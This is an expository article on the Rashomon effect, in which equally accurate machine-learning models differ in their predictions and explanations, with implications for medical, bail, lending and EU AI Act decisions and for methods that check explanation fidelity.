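Two networks with the same score usually behave differently on some cases. In December 2025, Gross, Betten and Spieker studied networks that behave identically, in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. They trained 100 small networks to drive a simulated taxi by imitating an optimal driver, changing only the random seed. The taxi had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They checked the networks with software that works out every situation a network could reach and the probability of each, rather than running a sample of trips. This exact check showed that 82 of the 100 networks behaved identically and always finished all five jobs.

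The researchers then ranked the ten inputs by saliency, an attribution based on how strongly a small change in each input affects the network's output. They list nine groups of networks with identical rankings, covering 21 of the 82 networks, which suggests that most of the others had unique rankings. But the differences were modest. In all nine groups, the same input ranked first, followed by fuel and the taxi's two coordinates in some order.

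Five networks with different rankings then faced longer shifts. The table gives the probability of completing every job:

| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

No test on the original task could have distinguished these networks, but on seven jobs one network always succeeded and two always failed. Gross and colleagues take this as evidence that the internal differences had practical consequences. The networks clearly differed inside, but the experiment doesn't show that the attributions detected the difference that mattered. To show that, the researchers would also have needed to test whether networks with identical rankings diverged less.

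Differences in attributions are weaker evidence that a model misdescribes its data than differences in shape functions are. A GAM's shape functions are the model itself, but an attribution is a separate explanation of the model, which can be unfaithful or, with methods such as SHAP, vary randomly between runs.

Even faithful attributions can differ between two networks without either network being wrong. The taxi takes whichever action has the highest output, so two networks can always choose the same action while their outputs respond differently to fuel. Redundant inputs cause the same problem in GAMs, and they are much more common in photographs, where neighbouring pixels are often nearly identical, than in a file with six inputs.

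In September 2026, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* examined which random parts of training cause such differences. The researchers trained pools of 100 networks, varying the starting weights, the order of the training data or dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training), separately or all together. Changing the starting weights generally produced the least agreement between attributions, and changing everything at once had much the same effect. The effect of the starting weights was clearer on three tabular datasets than on images. Four attribution methods gave similar patterns, so the result probably isn't specific to one method. The researchers caution that low agreement is not conclusive evidence that networks work in different ways.

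They also compared the networks' predictions directly, which avoids the problem of unfaithful attributions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the networks' average accuracy was about 86 percent. For up to about half of the test images, at least two near-equal networks gave different labels. This measure finds disagreement easily, since one differing network is enough, and the widest tolerance allowed accuracy gaps of three percentage points. But each photograph has only one correct label, so at least one network mislabeled every image on which they disagreed.

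## What goes wrong when high-stakes models are chosen by accuracy?

A disagreement between equally accurate models does harm only if someone relies on one of them without knowing about the others. This can easily happen if people trust whichever model predicts best.

### Do people choose this way?

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, recruited 327 people online, 286 of whom gave valid answers. Each person sorted 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive, then sorted them again while seeing a classifier's labels. The researchers randomly assigned each person a classifier that was 97, 76 or 3 percent accurate. They made the worst one by reversing the labels in its training data. Some people saw no explanation, and the rest saw about four highlighted words per tweet, either the words that most influenced the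 classifier or random ones. "Explanation fidelity" in the paper's title refers to how faithfully the explanations reflect the classifier, not to data fidelity.

Afterwards, everyone filled in a 19-item questionnaire about trust. The average scores, with standard deviations of about 0.5, were:

| Accuracy rate | Faithful explanation | Random words | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
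| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Accuracy had the largest effect on trust, and explanations never raised the trust that people reported. But when the 97 percent accurate classifier mislabelled a tweet, people with faithful explanations changed a correct answer to match it 36 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for people with no explanation. Each condition had only about 32 people, and this classifier gave each of them about one chance to make such a change, so the comparison is between roughly eleven people and two. Papenmeier and colleagues say the measure needs validating.

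The experiment supports the idea that people trust accurate systems more, but it doesn't show how they choose between models, because no participant had to choose. Its accuracy rates were also at least 21 percentage points apart, whereas the COMPAS models were nearly tied. And the participants could see the classifier's mistakes because they had just labelled the tweets themselves, while a doctor or loan officer usually has to rely on a reported score.

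Newer studies mostly test whether explanations make people more or less willing to follow a model, and their results differ. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which over 1,500 participants accepted a model's recommendations more often when it explained them, even when the recommendations were wrong. In a smaller test of a medical classifier, *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) similarly found that more explanation was associated with more confidence in the model when it was wrong. But *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) reports that showing feature importance made people agree less with a low-accuracy model (p = 0.043) and had no clear effect with a high-accuracy one. That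 study tested several styles of explanation, so one result just under the usual threshold of 0.05 is weak evidence. These findings don't show what people do when two equally accurate models contradict each other.

Software often chooses the model before the user sees any alternatives. Woźnica and colleagues point out that automated tools optimise a single score and return one best model, which suggests to users that only one answer is right. People with little training in machine learning are the most likely to use these tools, and they are also the least likely to know that other models performed just as well.

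Which model is most accurate also depends on the score used. In the comparison of AutoGluon and H2O, AutoGluon had the higher accuracy rate on 24 of 28 datasets, but H2O had the higher recall, the share of actual events that a model flags, on 25. Average recall was 0.74 for H2O and 0.56 for AutoGluon, although their average AUCs were almost equal, probably because H2O's models predict "yes" at lower probabilities. A hospital that wanted to miss as few deaths as possible would therefore choose differently from one that wanted the fewest mistakes overall.

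Chang and colleagues note that most studies using GAMs to find patterns in health, ecology or business data tried only one algorithm, typically a spline. Researchers chose it out of habit, without comparing models, and that choice determined which description of the data readers got. A good accuracy score could have reassured readers, but it couldn't have shown whether another algorithm would describe the data differently.

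### When the records reflect earlier decisions

The MIMIC-II intensive-care records cover 24,508 cases, and the patient died in 12 percent of them. One input, the PF ratio, measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Doctors usually don't measure it in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data filled the gaps with the average value, 332. As a result, many low-risk patients have a recorded value of exactly 332.

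EBM and FLAM both learned a sharp drop in risk at that value. Spline's curve could not bend sharply enough to follow the drop and was distorted between about 300 and 600. Chang and colleagues conclude that Spline underestimates the risk for patients in this range. Spline's AUC was 0.828, compared with 0.834 for the other two models, and each figure varied by about 0.01 between random splits.

Suppose 1,000 patients have real readings near 332 and a 15 percent risk of dying, and another 1,000 have filled-in values and a 5 percent risk. A smooth curve that can't separate the two groups estimates everyone's risk at about 10 percent, which is a third too low for the patients with real readings and twice the true risk for the others.

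EBM describes the data better, but it could still mislead a doctor. Almost all patients recorded at exactly 332 were never measured, so EBM gives a patient who really measures 332 the low risk of the unmeasured group. A doctor who thought the drop in risk had a physiological cause would conclude that 332 is an unusually safe level. The advantage of EBM's curve is that the drop looks odd enough to make someone ask where it came from.

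A similar problem arises with blood pressure. EBM's risk curve dips near 175, 200 and 225, while Spline and FLAM smooth or flatten the dips away. Tree models can produce false jumps, but if the dips are real, they reflect the more aggressive treatment that starts at those values. A hospital that used the predicted risks to decide whom to treat might then give a patient just above 175 less attention than one just below it, and so withhold the care that had lowered the risk.

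*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a case in which researchers saw this danger in time. A project in the 1990s tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. But another method, which produced readable rules, had learned from the same data that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

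Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. The researchers decided that the neural networks were too risky to use, because the networks had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see. They used logistic regression instead, although it was less accurate.

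Suppose that asthma patients have an 8 percent risk of dying with intensive care and a 20 percent risk without it, and that other patients have an 11 percent risk. A hospital admits anyone whose predicted risk is above 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how using a correct model could kill people. The model would predict 8 percent for asthma patients, and the hospital would send them home, where their risk is at least 20 percent. Testing the model on unseen patients would not reveal the danger, because the asthma patients in the test set had also received intensive care, and a model that treated asthma as dangerous would score worse on them.

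High data fidelity would not help here, because a model that matched the records perfectly would include the asthma pattern. Someone caught the problem because they could read the pattern and knew enough medicine to doubt it. Caruana and colleagues later fitted additive models, some with terms for pairs of inputs, to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Asthma also lowered the predicted risk in these models, but a doctor could see this on a plot and remove or redraw the curve. A sparse model might be harder to correct. If it left out asthma but included a related input, such as wheezing, doctors who followed it could send the same patients home without seeing asthma anywhere in the model.

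Bail records have the same flaw. A judge wants to know whether a defendant would return to court if released, but defendants held in jail almost always appear because they are in custody. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, studied 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania and found that only 0.01 percent of defendants denied bail failed to appear. A model trained on these records as if they showed what defendants would do when released learns to rate the people judges considered riskiest as very reliable.

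Steging and Zbiegień compared five ways of handling the detained defendants:

- keep the recorded outcomes
- assume that all of them would have failed to appear
- leave them out
- leave them out, but give more weight to released defendants who resemble them
- copy the outcomes of similar released defendants

They trained logistic regressions, random forests and boosted trees on each version of the data. The choice of version changed the predictions more than the choice of algorithm did, and it also changed which inputs mattered. Nine inputs were among the boosted trees' top 15 under all five methods, but another twelve made the list under only one to three.

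The scores did not show which version was right. Among defendants with a known outcome, the correlation between the boosted trees' predictions and what happened ranged only from 0.106 to 0.115, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This score is little evidence of how well the models predict for detained defendants, whom judges had picked out as different. Scoring the models on detained defendants' recorded outcomes would be worse, because it would reward a model for learning that jail keeps people from missing court. All the correlations are also too low to justify much confidence in any of these models' accounts.

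A defendant would have trouble challenging such a model. If it rates the defendant as likely to abscond because it assumes that similar people would have absconded, the defendant can't prove what those people would have done.

### Errors in small groups

An overall score can also hide errors that fall mainly on a few people. Chang and colleagues compared EBM with its sparser relative EBM-BF, group by group, on COMPAS and on Adult, a file of 1994 census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The log losses for some of the groups were:

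| Group | People in file | EBM | EBM-BF | Increase | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, all | 6,172 | 0.586 | 0.589 | 0.003 | 0.49% |
| Black | 3,175 | 0.591 | 0.595 | 0.004 | 0.72% |
| White | 2,103 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.000 | −0.02% |
| Asian | 31 | 0.470 | 0.500 | 0.030 | 6.48% |
| Native American | 11 | 0.571 | 0.558 | −0.013 | −2.26% |
| Adult, all | 32,561 | 0.265 | 0.279 | 0.014 | 5.27% |
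| White | 27,816 | 0.277 | 0.291 | 0.014 | 5.17% |
| Black | 3,124 | 0.163 | 0.171 | 0.008 | 5.37% |
| Other | 271 | 0.137 | 0.164 | 0.027 | 19.05% |
| Men | 21,790 | 0.321 | 0.336 | 0.015 | 4.78% |
| Women | 10,771 | 0.152 | 0.163 | 0.011 | 7.39% |

On COMPAS, the sparse model's log loss was 0.49 percent higher overall but 6.48 percent higher for Asian defendants. They make up half a percent of the dataset, so their extra loss adds only 0.00015 to the overall log loss, about a twentieth of the gap between the models. Someone comparing only overall log loss could not detect how much worse the sparse model does for this group.

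However, 31 people are too few to show that the sparse model is worse for Asian defendants. Each of the five random test sets would have contained four or five of them, and about 17 different people would have appeared in at least one set. Suppose their true risk is 25 percent, EBM predicts this correctly and EBM-BF predicts 31 percent. The expected gap in log loss would be 0.009, with a standard error of about 0.03 for 17 people, so a measured gap of either 0.030 or zero would not be surprising.

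The results for the 11 Native American defendants confirm how unstable these figures are. EBM-BF did better than EBM for this group, and removing sex from EBM lowered the group's loss by 5.32 percent. Chang and colleagues suggest that the two results are connected, because EBM-BF barely uses sex. They may be, but the test sets included only about six different people from this group, so chance is enough to explain both results.

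Removing race from EBM raised the loss for Asian defendants by 6.08 percent, almost as much as switching to EBM-BF did. This is consistent with EBM-BF doing worse for them because it uses race so little. But both results come from the same few people, so this one isn't independent evidence that the harm is real.

The Adult results involve more people, but there a more suitable score than AUC would have exposed the problem without a separate check of fidelity. The AUCs were 0.930 for EBM and 0.928 for EBM-BF, a smaller gap than the variation between splits, so a user choosing by AUC would call it a tie. Log loss, however, was 5.27 percent higher for EBM-BF overall and was higher in every group. If EBM were the best possible predictor, the log loss gap of 0.014 would allow EBM-BF's probabilities to be off by up to about 8 percentage points in root-mean-square terms. That might not matter to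 a lender who only ranked applicants, but it would matter to one who set interest rates by predicted probability.

Percentages also make the harm to some groups look larger than it is. Few women in the data earned over $50,000, so their incomes were easier to predict and their loss was low to begin with. Switching to the sparse model raised women's loss by 7.39 percent and men's by 4.78 percent, but men's loss rose more in absolute terms. Black people's loss also rose by a slightly larger percentage than white people's, but by a smaller amount. Of the groups in the table, only "Other" had a much larger increase by both measures, and it contains just 271 people.

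Removing sex from EBM gives stronger evidence. Women's loss rose from 0.152 to 0.161 and men's from 0.321 to 0.326, so the increase was larger for women in both absolute and percentage terms. With 10,771 women in the data, chance is a much less likely explanation. The overall loss rose by 2.34 percent, less than half the percentage increase for women.

Chang and colleagues conclude that sparse models are unfair to minorities. Their figures show that a good overall score can conceal such harm, but not that the harm usually falls on minorities. Their case for using denser models to look for bias is stronger, because a court that saw a race curve as flat as EBM-BF's could conclude that there is nothing to investigate.

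### Reasons for refusing a loan

A lender who refuses an applicant in the United States has to say why. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes the rules as they stood then. The lender must send a notice with specific reasons, in practice no more than four, such as "length of employment" or "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". These must be the "actual reasons" and include every principal one. The law requires what this report calls explanation faithfulness, but it doesn't require the lender to check whether another model, equally good at predicting default, would have led to different reasons.

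In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) measured how much the reasons for a prediction can vary. For each of five financial datasets, they trained 1,000 neural networks that differed only in their random starting weights and performed about equally well. They listed the five inputs that mattered most to each network's prediction for each person, and whether each input counted for or against that person. The table shows how well pairs of networks agreed on the four credit datasets. The first two columns of results use a version of SHAP, and the last uses SmoothGrad, which measures how the output responds to small changes in the inputs.

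| Dataset | Inputs | Share of the five reasons in common (SHAP) | All five the same (SHAP) | All five the same (SmoothGrad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity loans | 23 | 75% | 18% | 6% |
| German Credit | 70 | 68% | 11% | 1% |
| Default Credit | 90 | 82% | 29% | 0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 85% | 39% | 57% |

Two networks usually agreed on three or four of the five reasons but seldom on all five. The inputs at the top of the lists rarely changed direction between networks, so a high income would seldom count against an applicant in one network's explanation and for them in another's. Inputs lower on the lists often changed direction. On the home equity data, two networks agreed on the direction of all 23 inputs for only about 2 percent of applicants.

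Real lenders' models might vary less. Ley and colleagues left out common techniques that restrain a network's weights, because these might have reduced the disagreement they wanted to study. Some of the differences would also disappear in a letter giving the reasons for a decision. The German and Default Credit files have so many inputs because the researchers split each category, such as type of job, into separate yes-or-no columns, and two columns could lead to the same stated reason. Random variation in SHAP itself probably doesn't explain the results, because Ley and colleagues report that their SHAP values had stabilised.

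The law leaves further room for choice even with only one model. Barocas and colleagues quote official guidance that suggests two ways to find the principal reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just qualified, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant has 20 points for income and 10 for length of employment. Under the guidance, the lender could name income as the bigger shortfall, because people who only just qualified average 30 and 14, or length of employment, because all applicants average 28 and 22.

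An applicant who contests a refusal because they suspect a mistake in their file needs to know which inputs this particular model used, and a notice that reports them faithfully helps. But if the notice lists only the four most important inputs and the mistake is in the fifth, the applicant may never look for it. Another equally accurate model might have given that input the most weight.

A rejected loan applicant who wants to qualify next time needs advice that will still apply then. Barocas and colleagues point out that such advice assumes the model won't change much. A lender who retrains its network every few months could tell someone in January to reduce their debts, then refuse them in June mainly because of their short employment history. In Ley and colleagues' experiments, averaging several networks made the reasons for decisions more consistent, but consistent reasons can still be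 wrong about who repays.

The hardest claim for the applicant to support is that the lender misjudged the risk. The applicant would have to show that equally accurate models disagree about the case, but outsiders don't have access to those models or the data needed to build them. The lender can truthfully answer that its model is as accurate as any other and that the notice states its actual reasons, but both can be true even if those reasons are wrong about people like the applicant.

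### Accuracy for individuals under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act may help such people. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, argue that the Act's accuracy requirements apply to individuals as well as averages. The Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" but doesn't define accuracy. When the European Commission asked standards bodies to work out the details, it told them to interpret accuracy as a system's ability to do the task it was designed for, and not to confuse it with statistical accuracy.

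Their main evidence is an annex on the technical documents that a provider, the company that develops a system, must prepare for the authorities. These documents must cover accuracy for the "specific persons" on whom the provider intends the system to be used, as well as overall accuracy. A similar rule covers the information that the provider gives to deployers, the organisations that use the system, but only "when appropriate". Frohnapfel and colleagues infer that high average accuracy can't be enough. They argue that if equally accurate models give different predictions for someone, none of them is reliable for that person, and the provider should disclose this.

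Frohnapfel and colleagues leave a phrase out of their quotation, which weakens their argument. The full text published by the European Commission refers to "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could argue that reporting accuracy separately for women, older people or other groups satisfies the rule. Such reporting would still be useful for exposing gaps like the ones on the Adult data, but it would not show an individual applicant whether the models agree about them. Frohnapfel and colleagues present their method as one possible way to comply, and accept that some of their recommendations go beyond the Act.

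They propose a conflict ratio for each person. If $n_1$ of the near-equal models predict yes and $n_0$ predict no, it is

$$\frac{\min(n_1, n_0)}{n_1+n_0}$$

If 70 of 100 models would approve a loan and 30 would refuse it, the ratio is 0.3. The maximum is 0.5, when the models split evenly. The provider can't know in advance whom the system will judge, so it would supply a tool that calculates the ratio for anyone. The deployer would then send cases with a high ratio to a human.

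Calculating the share of people who get conflicting predictions from near-equal models takes fairly little computation. On a simplified version of the COMPAS data, 500 decision trees were enough to find that 48 percent of people had at least one tree disagreeing with the rest. A complete search, which found more than two million near-equal trees, put the figure at 52 percent. A single disagreeing tree among two million is enough to count someone, so these percentages are less alarming than they sound. The share also depends on how the models are varied. In a simulation where half the people had outcomes that were pure chance, trees trained on the same cases mostly agreed about those people. Training on random resamples of the cases revealed much more of the conflict, so a provider who changed only the settings could report a misleadingly low share.

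Some of the models were also only loosely comparable in accuracy. In the main experiment, which predicted whether people had a job, the best model was 77.6 percent accurate, and the researchers included any model within ten percentage points of that. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from some models being less accurate than others.

A more basic problem is that the ratio depends on where the deployer sets the cut-off between yes and no. If the cut-off is 50 percent, two models that put someone's risk at 49 and 51 percent count as conflicting, while two that put it at 20 and 45 percent count as agreeing. A high ratio may only mean that someone is a borderline case, though that is still a good reason for a human to review the decision. A low ratio doesn't make a decision safe either, since in the pneumonia example every accurate model could recommend sending the asthma patients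 home.

Nobody will be able to test this argument in practice until the duties apply, and they have been delayed. When Frohnapfel and colleagues wrote, the rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the date to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties begin on August 2, 2028, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*. The technical standards that will shape how companies measure accuracy are also late. The European Commission said in 2026 that the standards bodies had missed their August 2025 deadline and were still working on them.

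Even if regulators adopt the conflict ratio, it will compare only the models' decisions. The ratio is zero for two models that refuse an applicant for different reasons, so a lender could not tell from it that the models give different accounts of who repays. The same annex requires providers to describe the technical measures that help deployers interpret a system's output, but a provider could presumably comply by faithfully explaining a model that misdescribes its data.

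## How can a model be chosen with fidelity in view?

A user with several models of nearly equal accuracy can't measure their fidelity directly, but can still catch particular kinds of error. It makes sense to check the explanation tool first, because a faulty tool makes every later comparison unreliable.

### Errors from the explanation tool

Measuring an input's importance by shuffling its values can mislead when inputs are related, because shuffling creates cases that could not exist. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. After shuffling, the model must predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women, and the drop in accuracy depends partly on how the model behaves in cases where it had no training data.

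One test used an outcome generated from ten inputs with known coefficients. Inputs $x_1$ to $x_5$ each had a coefficient of 1, and $x_9$ had 1.2. When the inputs were independent, shuffling each one to measure its importance ranked them correctly for random forests, neural networks and linear regressions. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling ranked both above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ for the forests and networks, and often above $x_9$. The ranking was still correct for the linear regressions.

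A simpler simulation shows how this happens in a forest. The outcome was $x_1$ plus noise, and $x_2$ was correlated with $x_1$ but had no effect. Shuffling creates cases with high $x_1$ and low $x_2$, a combination that almost never occurs in the training data. Each tree's predictions for these cases come from training cases where both inputs are high or both are low. The forest's predictions there therefore vary with $x_2$, which makes $x_2$ look important.

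Removing an input and retraining the model avoids impossible cases, but it measures only what the input adds to the others. In the earlier example with two inputs correlated at 0.99, removing either one raises the squared error from 1.000 to 1.005, so each looks useless. Removing both raises it to 1.995. Hooker and Mentch therefore recommend removing correlated inputs together as well as separately.

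Retraining for every input can take a long time. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, offer a quicker test of whether shuffling has misled the user of a random forest. A tree bases its prediction on the training cases that fall in the same leaf as the new case, so if those cases are far away, the tree is extrapolating. The test works as follows:

1. Add a column of random numbers to the data and train the forest.
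2. Shuffle one real input, and measure the average distance between each shuffled case and the training cases in its leaves.
3. Do the same for the random column, which is independent of every other input.
4. Test whether the distances for the real input are larger than those for the random column by more than chance would explain.

On simulated data with eight inputs, two of them correlated at 0.75, the test gave the correlated pair p-values of about 0.0002 or less, while the median for the other inputs was above 0.5. The test also detected a pair of inputs that were uncorrelated but dependent. It fails when there are many inputs, because all the distances become similar. Foote and Krizanc suggest first combining correlated inputs into a few summaries, but then the user learns the importance of groups rather than of single inputs.

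GAMs largely avoid this problem, because the user can read their curves without shuffling anything.

For other models, the tool may report differences that have little to do with how the models behave. Spieker and colleagues took pairs of near-equal models for which SHAP named different top inputs, and checked whether each model was more sensitive than the other to its own top input. The check failed for 76 percent of such pairs on house prices and 66 percent on wine quality. If sensitivity had nothing to do with the SHAP rankings, about 75 percent would fail, because both comparisons have to come out right and each would do so half the time by chance. So a user could learn almost nothing from the different rankings about how the models differed. Such pairs made up only 10 to 12 percent of all comparisons, and the experiment used 50 test cases per dataset.

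LIME, by contrast, named the same top input for all 27 wine models on almost every test case. The models may really have relied most on the same input, or LIME may have missed differences between them.

Scores for the quality of an explanation don't necessarily help a user distinguish models of nearly equal accuracy. Many of these scores compare an explanation with an ideal one, such as a linear model's coefficients, but use only the order and signs of the inputs. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that a model with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 then has the same ideal explanation as one with 0.5 and 0.3. But the first model weights the first input 2.3 times as heavily as the second input, compared with only 1.7 times in the other model.

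AXE takes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and finds the cases most similar to the one being explained on those inputs alone. The explanation scores well if the model's predictions for those cases match its prediction for the case being explained. In ten tests by its developers on models rigged to hide their use of a protected input, AXE always scored the correct explanation higher, while one older measure failed three times and another failed seven times.

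AXE can give a wrong explanation a high score when inputs are correlated, because it scores an explanation by how well the inputs it lists predict the model's output, whether or not the model uses them. If a model used only $x_1$, and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.99 with $x_1$, an explanation that credited $x_2$ would score almost as well as the right one. AXE also tests only whether an explanation is faithful to the model, so an explanation can get a perfect score even if the model is wrong about the data.

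### Refitting on resampled data

An explanation can describe the model correctly and still owe much to the particular sample. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, use a way of separating these errors that Molnar and others had proposed earlier. Let $\Psi_f$ be the explanation of the true pattern, such as one point on a partial dependence curve, and $\Psi_{\hat f}$ the same explanation computed from a fitted model. Over many possible samples,

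$$E\big[(\Psi_{\hat f}-\Psi_f)^2\big] = \mathrm{Bias}^2 + \mathrm{Variance}$$

Bias and variance mean the same as in Shmueli's decomposition, but here they apply to explanations instead of predictions. The limited number of test cases also adds sampling error. More test cases reduce this error but not the bias.

To estimate the variance, the user refits the model $k$ times on resampled data and computes the explanation each time on cases left out of that fit. If $s^2$ is the variance among the $k$ explanations, the variance of their average is roughly

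$$\Big(\frac1k + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\Big)s^2$$

The usual formula has only the $1/k$ term. The other term accounts for the many cases that the resamples share. With 15 refits, each trained on 80 percent of the data and tested on the rest, this added term makes the interval 2.2 times as wide. Golchian and Wright found that intervals without this correction were generally too narrow.

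Refitting can reveal that a dip appears in only a few of the 15 curves, but it can't reveal bias. An algorithm that rounds off every sharp drop will do so in all 15 refits, so the interval will be narrow and the wrong curve will look well established. Golchian and Wright's simulations don't test for this, because an interval counted as correct if it contained the algorithm's own average explanation, not the true one.

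Refitting also can't repair mistakes in data preparation. In a dataset of 1,599 red wines, Golchian and Wright deleted 40 percent of the values at random and filled each gap with the input's average. The fitted models greatly understated the importance of alcohol, the most important input. The squared error rose from 0.41 to 0.48, but a user without the complete data could not have noticed the increase. Filling the gaps several times with different plausible values and pooling the results kept the error at 0.42. In simulations, this method also usually gave more realistic intervals, though it can do worse when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself.

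### Planting a known pattern

Semi-synthetic data can reveal bias that refitting misses. Chang and colleagues used such data to rank algorithms by their total distance from the truth. A user who doubts one particular pattern can instead put that pattern into the data and test whether a model recovers it.

Suppose a tree-based GAM shows a drop in risk at a blood pressure of 175. The user generates 100 datasets with such a drop and 100 with a smooth curve. If the algorithm finds a drop in 90 of the datasets that have one and in 10 of the smooth ones, then finding one in the real data multiplies the odds that it exists by nine. Someone who thought a drop was 20 percent likely should now think it is 69 percent likely. If the algorithm instead finds a drop in 60 of the smooth datasets, the probability rises to only 27 percent.

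The reliability of these percentages depends on the planted patterns. The real curve may look like none of them, and the way the data are generated can favour some algorithms over others. A user should therefore plant several kinds of pattern, including some in which inputs interact, and add as much noise as the real outcomes have. Choosing the patterns before looking at the fitted curves also helps, because a user who already prefers one model may otherwise choose patterns that suit it.

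### What the good models have in common

A user who compares four candidates may miss a fifth that scores as well and gives a different account. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) propose looking at the whole Rashomon set. They measure how much a model $f$ relies on an input by

$$MR(f) = \frac{\text{expected loss after switching the input's values between cases}}{\text{expected loss without switching}}$$

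An $MR$ of 1 means no reliance, and an $MR$ of 2 means that switching doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest $MR$ among all the near-equal models in a class.

For the example with two inputs correlated at 0.99, Fisher and colleagues' formula for linear models gives these values, with the true formula in the first row:

| Model | Squared error | Reliance on $x_1$ | Conditional reliance on $x_1$ |
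|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5x_1+0.5x_2$ | 1.000 | 1.50 | 1.01 |
| $x_2$ | 1.005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $x_1$ | 1.005 | 2.98 | 1.02 |
| $1.5x_1-0.5x_2$ | 1.020 | 5.38 | 1.03 |

Model class reliance runs from 1.00 to 2.98 with a tolerance of 0.5 percent, and from about 0.99 to 5.38 with a tolerance of 2 percent. Both ranges contain the true value of 1.50, but the user can't tell where in the range it lies. The result would be more useful if the lowest value were well above 1, which would mean that every good model in the class relies on the input, or if the highest value were close to 1, which would mean that none does.

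The range is so wide partly because switching values creates the impossible cases that Hooker and Mentch warn about. Fisher and colleagues also define a conditional version, which switches values only between cases that match on the other inputs. At a tolerance of 2 percent, its range is 0.99 to 1.03. This correctly shows that $x_1$ adds little information beyond $x_2$, but it doesn't show that the two together drive the outcome.

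The range may also miss the true value if no model of nearly equal accuracy in the class relies on the input as much as the true pattern does. Fisher and colleagues accept a similar assumption in their study of COMPAS. They fitted flexible models to the COMPAS scores, not to re-arrests, and concluded that race, sex and their stand-ins were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. Calculating the range is easy for linear models but remains an open problem for neural networks.

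The range can also change greatly from sample to sample. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (*The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, 2023) resampled a dataset of 124 cases 500 times and found the near-equal models for each resample. Their number varied from ten to more than ten thousand. On one resample, reliance on an input called $X_2$ ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, where 0 means no reliance, so a good model could do without it. On another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so every good model relied on it.

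Donnelly and colleagues therefore combine resampling with the Rashomon set. For $B$ resamples and any level of reliance $k$, they compute

$$\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{\text{near-equal models on resample } b \text{ with reliance at most } k}{\text{all near-equal models on resample } b}$$

Each resample has the same weight, regardless of how many near-equal models it has. Suppose 9 of 10 near-equal models use an input on one resample and 1,000 of 10,000 use it on another. The average share is 50 percent, whereas pooling all the models would give about 10 percent. The result is a distribution of importance for each input instead of only a range.

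This method correctly separated all the inputs that mattered from those that didn't on data generated from four known formulas. Four other methods did too, which shows that a test with a planted pattern can be too easy to distinguish between methods. Donnelly and colleagues then checked whether an interval computed from one dataset contained the true formula's reliance on each input in new datasets. Their method's intervals did 95 percent of the time, while each alternative's intervals almost never did for at least one input.

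They also applied the method to 14,614 HIV-infected cells, to find genes associated with high levels of the virus. The top gene was LINC00486, which no earlier work had linked to HIV. On average, 78 percent of the near-equal decision trees relied on it. That figure is a share of models, not the probability that the gene affects HIV. The researchers had kept only the 100 genes that individually best separated the cells, so the method had little chance of finding a gene that matters only in combination with others.

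Donnelly and colleagues prove that their distribution approaches the true one by assuming that if a set of models comes close to the true process in its losses, it also comes close in the importance of its inputs. That assumption is close to the question at issue. They argue that it is realistic for linear models and GAMs. It fails if two inputs are exact copies, since models can then divide the credit between them in any way without changing their loss. If the inputs are nearly copies, the assumption may hold only when the losses are closer than anyone could confirm with a realistic test set.

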